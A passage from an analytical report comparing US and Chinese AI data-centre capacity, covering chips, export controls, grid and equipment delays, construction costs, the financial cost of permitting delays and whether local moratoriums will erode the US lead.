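The first row, from Everlyn and colleagues, covers data centres of all kinds. Their total for China excludes about 20 GW of projects with opening dates and another 30 GW of announcements. Other published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15, so even the ratio between the two countries' capacities is uncertain.

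*China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Tian and Wen, 2026) reports that in 2025 China added more than three times France's entire generating capacity of about 150 GW, and that it plans to add another 1,500 GW by 2030, or 300 GW a year. Two-thirds of the planned capacity will be renewable, and a gigawatt of solar panels produces far less electricity over a year than a gigawatt of nuclear or coal. The US figure for additions is from the Energy Information Administration and leaves out small installations such as rooftop panels.

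The AI shares quoted by Phillips-Robins and colleagues are 18 months old, and no newer count by country has appeared. They come from Epoch AI's data on large clusters and measure computing performance, not the number of sites. The latest version of Epoch AI's database covers 99 AI data centres with 15.7 GW of computing power. The five largest are all in the United States and make up 28% of that total. But Epoch AI began by tracking US sites, and its *AI data centers* estimates that the database covered only 44% of the world's AI computing in September. A US share calculated from it would probably be too high.

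### When faster approval adds compute

A data centre needs both chips and power, so whichever is scarcer limits its usable compute. Suppose two companies each have 500 MW of power ready. The first has chips as efficient as those at Abilene, and the second has chips like those at Horinger.

| | Short of power | Short of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips available (H100-equivalents) | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
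| Power needed to run them all | 810 MW | 210 MW |
| Power ready | 500 MW | 500 MW |
| Usable compute | 620,000 | 100,000 |
| Gain from another 100 MW | 124,000 | 0 |

If faster approval gives the first company another 100 MW, its usable compute rises by a fifth. The second company already has an empty data hall, so faster approval would give it another empty hall and no more usable compute.

China as a whole resembles the second company. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 H100-equivalents each, they equal about 690,000 H100s, which is less than the Abilene campus alone. Running them all at Horinger's efficiency would take about 1.4 GW, or 6% of China's existing data-centre capacity. Older halls can't always cool AI servers, and China also has Nvidia chips and other domestic ones, but the gap between 1.4 GW and the existing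 capacity is wide enough to allow for both.

### Chips and export controls

US export controls stop China from buying the best Nvidia chips and much of the equipment it would need to make equivalents. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that the chips Huawei produces have about 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. Phillips-Robins and colleagues quote a lower estimate, that China will make 1–2% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026.

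The controls also limit Huawei's supply of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows, but its advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory should grow from almost 3-fold to 9-fold over the same period.

Chinese companies act as if they are short of chips. Huawei has postponed selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a gigawatt-scale site in Inner Mongolia, and the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make (TechNode, 2026). The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre* reports that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, ran short of compute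 after releasing a popular model and paused new sign-ups. Everlyn and colleagues find both high vacancy in Chinese data centres and a shortage of AI capacity.

A change in US policy could ease China's chip shortage faster than domestic production could. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. China could probably supply electricity for these chips quickly, and its abundant power would then matter much more than it does now.

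### Generation, the grid and equipment

The United States has the chips but often lacks the electricity connections to run them. One Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that "power rules everything right now". In 2023 a new US power plant waited an average of five years for a grid connection, whereas plants built from 2000 to 2007 typically waited less than two. Construction of new transmission lines fell from an average of 2,000 miles a year in 2012–2016 to 700 miles a year in 2017–2021.

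Faster permits would help with some of these delays, particularly for power lines, but would do little to speed up equipment deliveries. Large transformers now take more than two years to arrive in North America, and sometimes five. Before the pandemic, they took one year. Large gas turbines take two to three years or more, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, is sold out through 2028.

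China's grid companies are state-owned and invest ahead of demand. Everlyn and colleagues report that the companies plan to spend more than $746 billion in 2026–2030, 40% more than in their previous plan. This gives China an advantage, which comes more from two decades of investment than from quick decisions on individual data centres. From 2005 to 2024, the increase in China's annual electricity generation was more than 20 times the increase in the United States.

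On-site gas generation explains much of how quickly the United States builds data centres. It can let a data centre start operating a year or more sooner, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that without it US timelines would look more like Germany's. Many US states make these gas plants easy to approve. Permitting rules therefore affect how fast the United States builds, but lenient rules on gas turbines currently help developers about as clearly as strict land-use rules hurt them.

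### Labour and money

Construction costs less in China because labour is cheaper and building is quicker. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in the United States, which would save $1.6 billion on a 400 MW site. The IEA puts the total cost, including computers, at $40 million to $50 million per megawatt, so the saving is only about a tenth of the total. A shortage of electricians could delay a US site by months, which would matter more than their wages.

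Money does not seem to be the main limit in either country yet. After studying Anthropic's expansion, Epoch AI judged in August 2026 that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more AI computing. But it also found five of the largest US technology companies on course to spend more on construction and equipment in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and all three spent more cash than they generated. Finance could become the limit if lenders lose confidence. Delays would then make borrowing harder, because interest accumulates before a site earns anything.

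### What a delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the cost of delay with a financial model of a 100 MW US data centre worth about $10 billion over its life. The model assumes strong demand for computing, so delay would cost less in a weak market.

| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
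| Three-month delay | $178 million |

These figures help explain why developers try to avoid a contested vote. They also suggest that developers could afford to offer neighbours far more than they usually do. In the earlier example, a data centre reduced the combined value of 1,000 nearby homes by $7.5 million. Compensating every owner in full would cost the developer less than a twentieth as much as a three-month delay.

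The same researchers found that US projects move faster than those in most of the ten countries they studied, and that only the United Arab Emirates is faster. China is not one of the ten. The US median of 24 months is measured from final approval and assumes a favourable state such as Texas, so it gives almost no information about the effect of local opposition.

Permits can matter even at the fastest site, xAI's Colossus 2. Epoch AI suggests that xAI may have put its turbines in Mississippi to get faster approval. When opponents asked a court in May 2026 to shut the turbines down, xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them, according to Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. If the court had agreed, it could have stopped the largest AI data centre in the world. Air permits, at least, can therefore determine whether a company can use chips it has already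 installed.

A country whose government can clear land at will does not necessarily build faster. Satellite images show that villages at Horinger were demolished to make way for data centres, yet the site took almost three years to reach 170 MW.

### The case that opposition will cost the United States its lead

People who fear this outcome can accept that China is short of chips today. They argue that the shortage is temporary, either because Huawei will improve or because the United States will relax its controls. New power lines and plants take most of a decade, so they think it would be too late to start building them once power is the only difference between the two countries. OpenAI warns that the United States can't keep its advantage if an "electron gap" with China persists, and Elon Musk predicts that China will "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power.

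A developer that gets compute early may also be able to train better models, earn more from them and use them to speed up its own research. Opposition is also growing in the places that matter most for data centres. Texas has 15 of the sites in Epoch AI's database, more than any other state. DIGITIMES's *China's AI data center catch-up hinges on three US policy scenarios* (2026) says the election of a Democratic governor in Texas has added uncertainty for projects already delayed by grid connections and environmental reviews.

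The Carnegie model ranks ten countries by returns to investors. In the model, a further one-year delay would drop the United States from second to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada. China is not among the four countries that would rank above it.

Most of the executives who make this argument would gain from the policies it supports. OpenAI and xAI need power, and Nvidia sells more chips when more data centres open. That is a reason to prefer records with dates to the executives' estimates, though they may still be right about the grid.

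### The case that it will not

The US lead is large compared with the capacity opponents have stopped. If the two countries added AI computing in proportion to their shares in May 2025, opposition would have to block about four-fifths of new US capacity for China to add as much. The projects Heatmap counted as cancelled in 2026 total at least 5 GW by the earlier estimate, compared with 56 GW in place in the United States. Many of the cancelled projects would never have opened anyway.

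Some large projects have also gone ahead despite opposition. By April 2026, construction had started at all seven US sites of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion building programme, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Residents opposed a site in Michigan, and Lordstown, Ohio, which has another of the sites, has banned future data centres. Epoch AI still calls political opposition a real factor.

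This argument is convincing for the next two years, because the sites that will open by then already have land and permits and have ordered their chips. It is weaker for 2029 and beyond, because past shares can't show what would happen if moratoriums spread while export controls loosen. Those two changes together would reduce the US lead far more than either one alone.

### The case for building more slowly

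Some opponents would accept a smaller US lead, for reasons that don't depend on whether China catches up. More time lets a utility build power lines before bills rise, and lets a regulator require pollution controls before turbines start running. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that one gas plant for a Google data centre in Texas could emit more carbon dioxide each year than the city of San Francisco. Waiting also reduces the risk of building for customers who never come, as some Chinese cities did. Because chips keep improving, a data centre that opens a year later can usually do more computing per megawatt.

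People who worry about AI itself have another reason to favour slower construction, because slower growth in compute could give researchers and governments more time to make powerful systems safe. The usual reply is that a slowdown in one country gives its rivals more influence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who want democracies to stay ahead partly for safety reasons, want democratic countries to build a larger share of the total but don't call for faster construction overall.

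Refusing local permits for data centres is a poor way to slow AI. A county board can't tell whether a data centre will train a frontier model or store hospital records, and a refusal may only move the same chips to a place with weaker pollution rules. Delay is easiest to justify when it allows time for a specific improvement, such as installing a cleaner generator or finishing a power line.

### When the moratoriums would show up in the figures

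Capacity figures can't yet show the effect of the 2026 moratoriums. The US median time from final approval to opening is 24 months, so a project about to get its final approval in June 2026 would normally have opened around the middle of 2028. A project whose developer was only about to apply would have taken about 17 months longer, opening in late 2029. Any fall in new capacity before 2028 is likely to have other causes.

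The computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since 2024, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* forecast in June 2026 that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. This slowdown could be mistaken for an effect of local opposition, but the forecast was based on construction that was already under way before local governments adopted most of the current moratoriums.

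Researchers could detect a change sooner by tracking earlier stages of development, such as the number of complete zoning applications, signed grid agreements and new land clearings each quarter. They could also compare counties that adopted a moratorium with similar counties that did not. If land clearing fell in the counties with a moratorium and rose by the same amount in the others, opposition would have moved construction without reducing it. A national fall in 2027 would be good evidence that opposition had reduced construction if chips were plentiful and lenders were willing, but weak evidence if chips were scarce, because the shortage could explain the fall.

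### Do blocked projects move abroad?

Nobody has documented a significant number of blocked US projects moving to other countries. Moving to another US county is usually easier, since the developer keeps the same suppliers, tax rules and customers. Moving abroad makes sense mainly if it saves many months, and few countries in the Carnegie study build as fast as the United States.

Companies also build data centres abroad to serve local users or collect subsidies, so growth abroad does not by itself show that opposition in the United States pushed projects overseas. To show that, researchers would have to match a withdrawn US project with new foreign capacity for the same company, and find that the company had not already planned the foreign site.

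Computing has clearly moved abroad from China, for a different reason. Chinese companies lease data centres in other countries and rent chips from Western cloud providers to use hardware they can't import. ServerNews, a Russian trade site that cites the South China Morning Post, puts this remote computing at the equivalent of 1 million H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure exceeds the total number of 910C chips Huawei had sold by March. Everlyn and colleagues expect the capacity Chinese companies lease abroad to double between 2026 and 2029, to almost 4 GW. Counting only the data centres in China therefore understates the computing that Chinese companies can use, and some of the data centres disputed in American towns may end up serving them.
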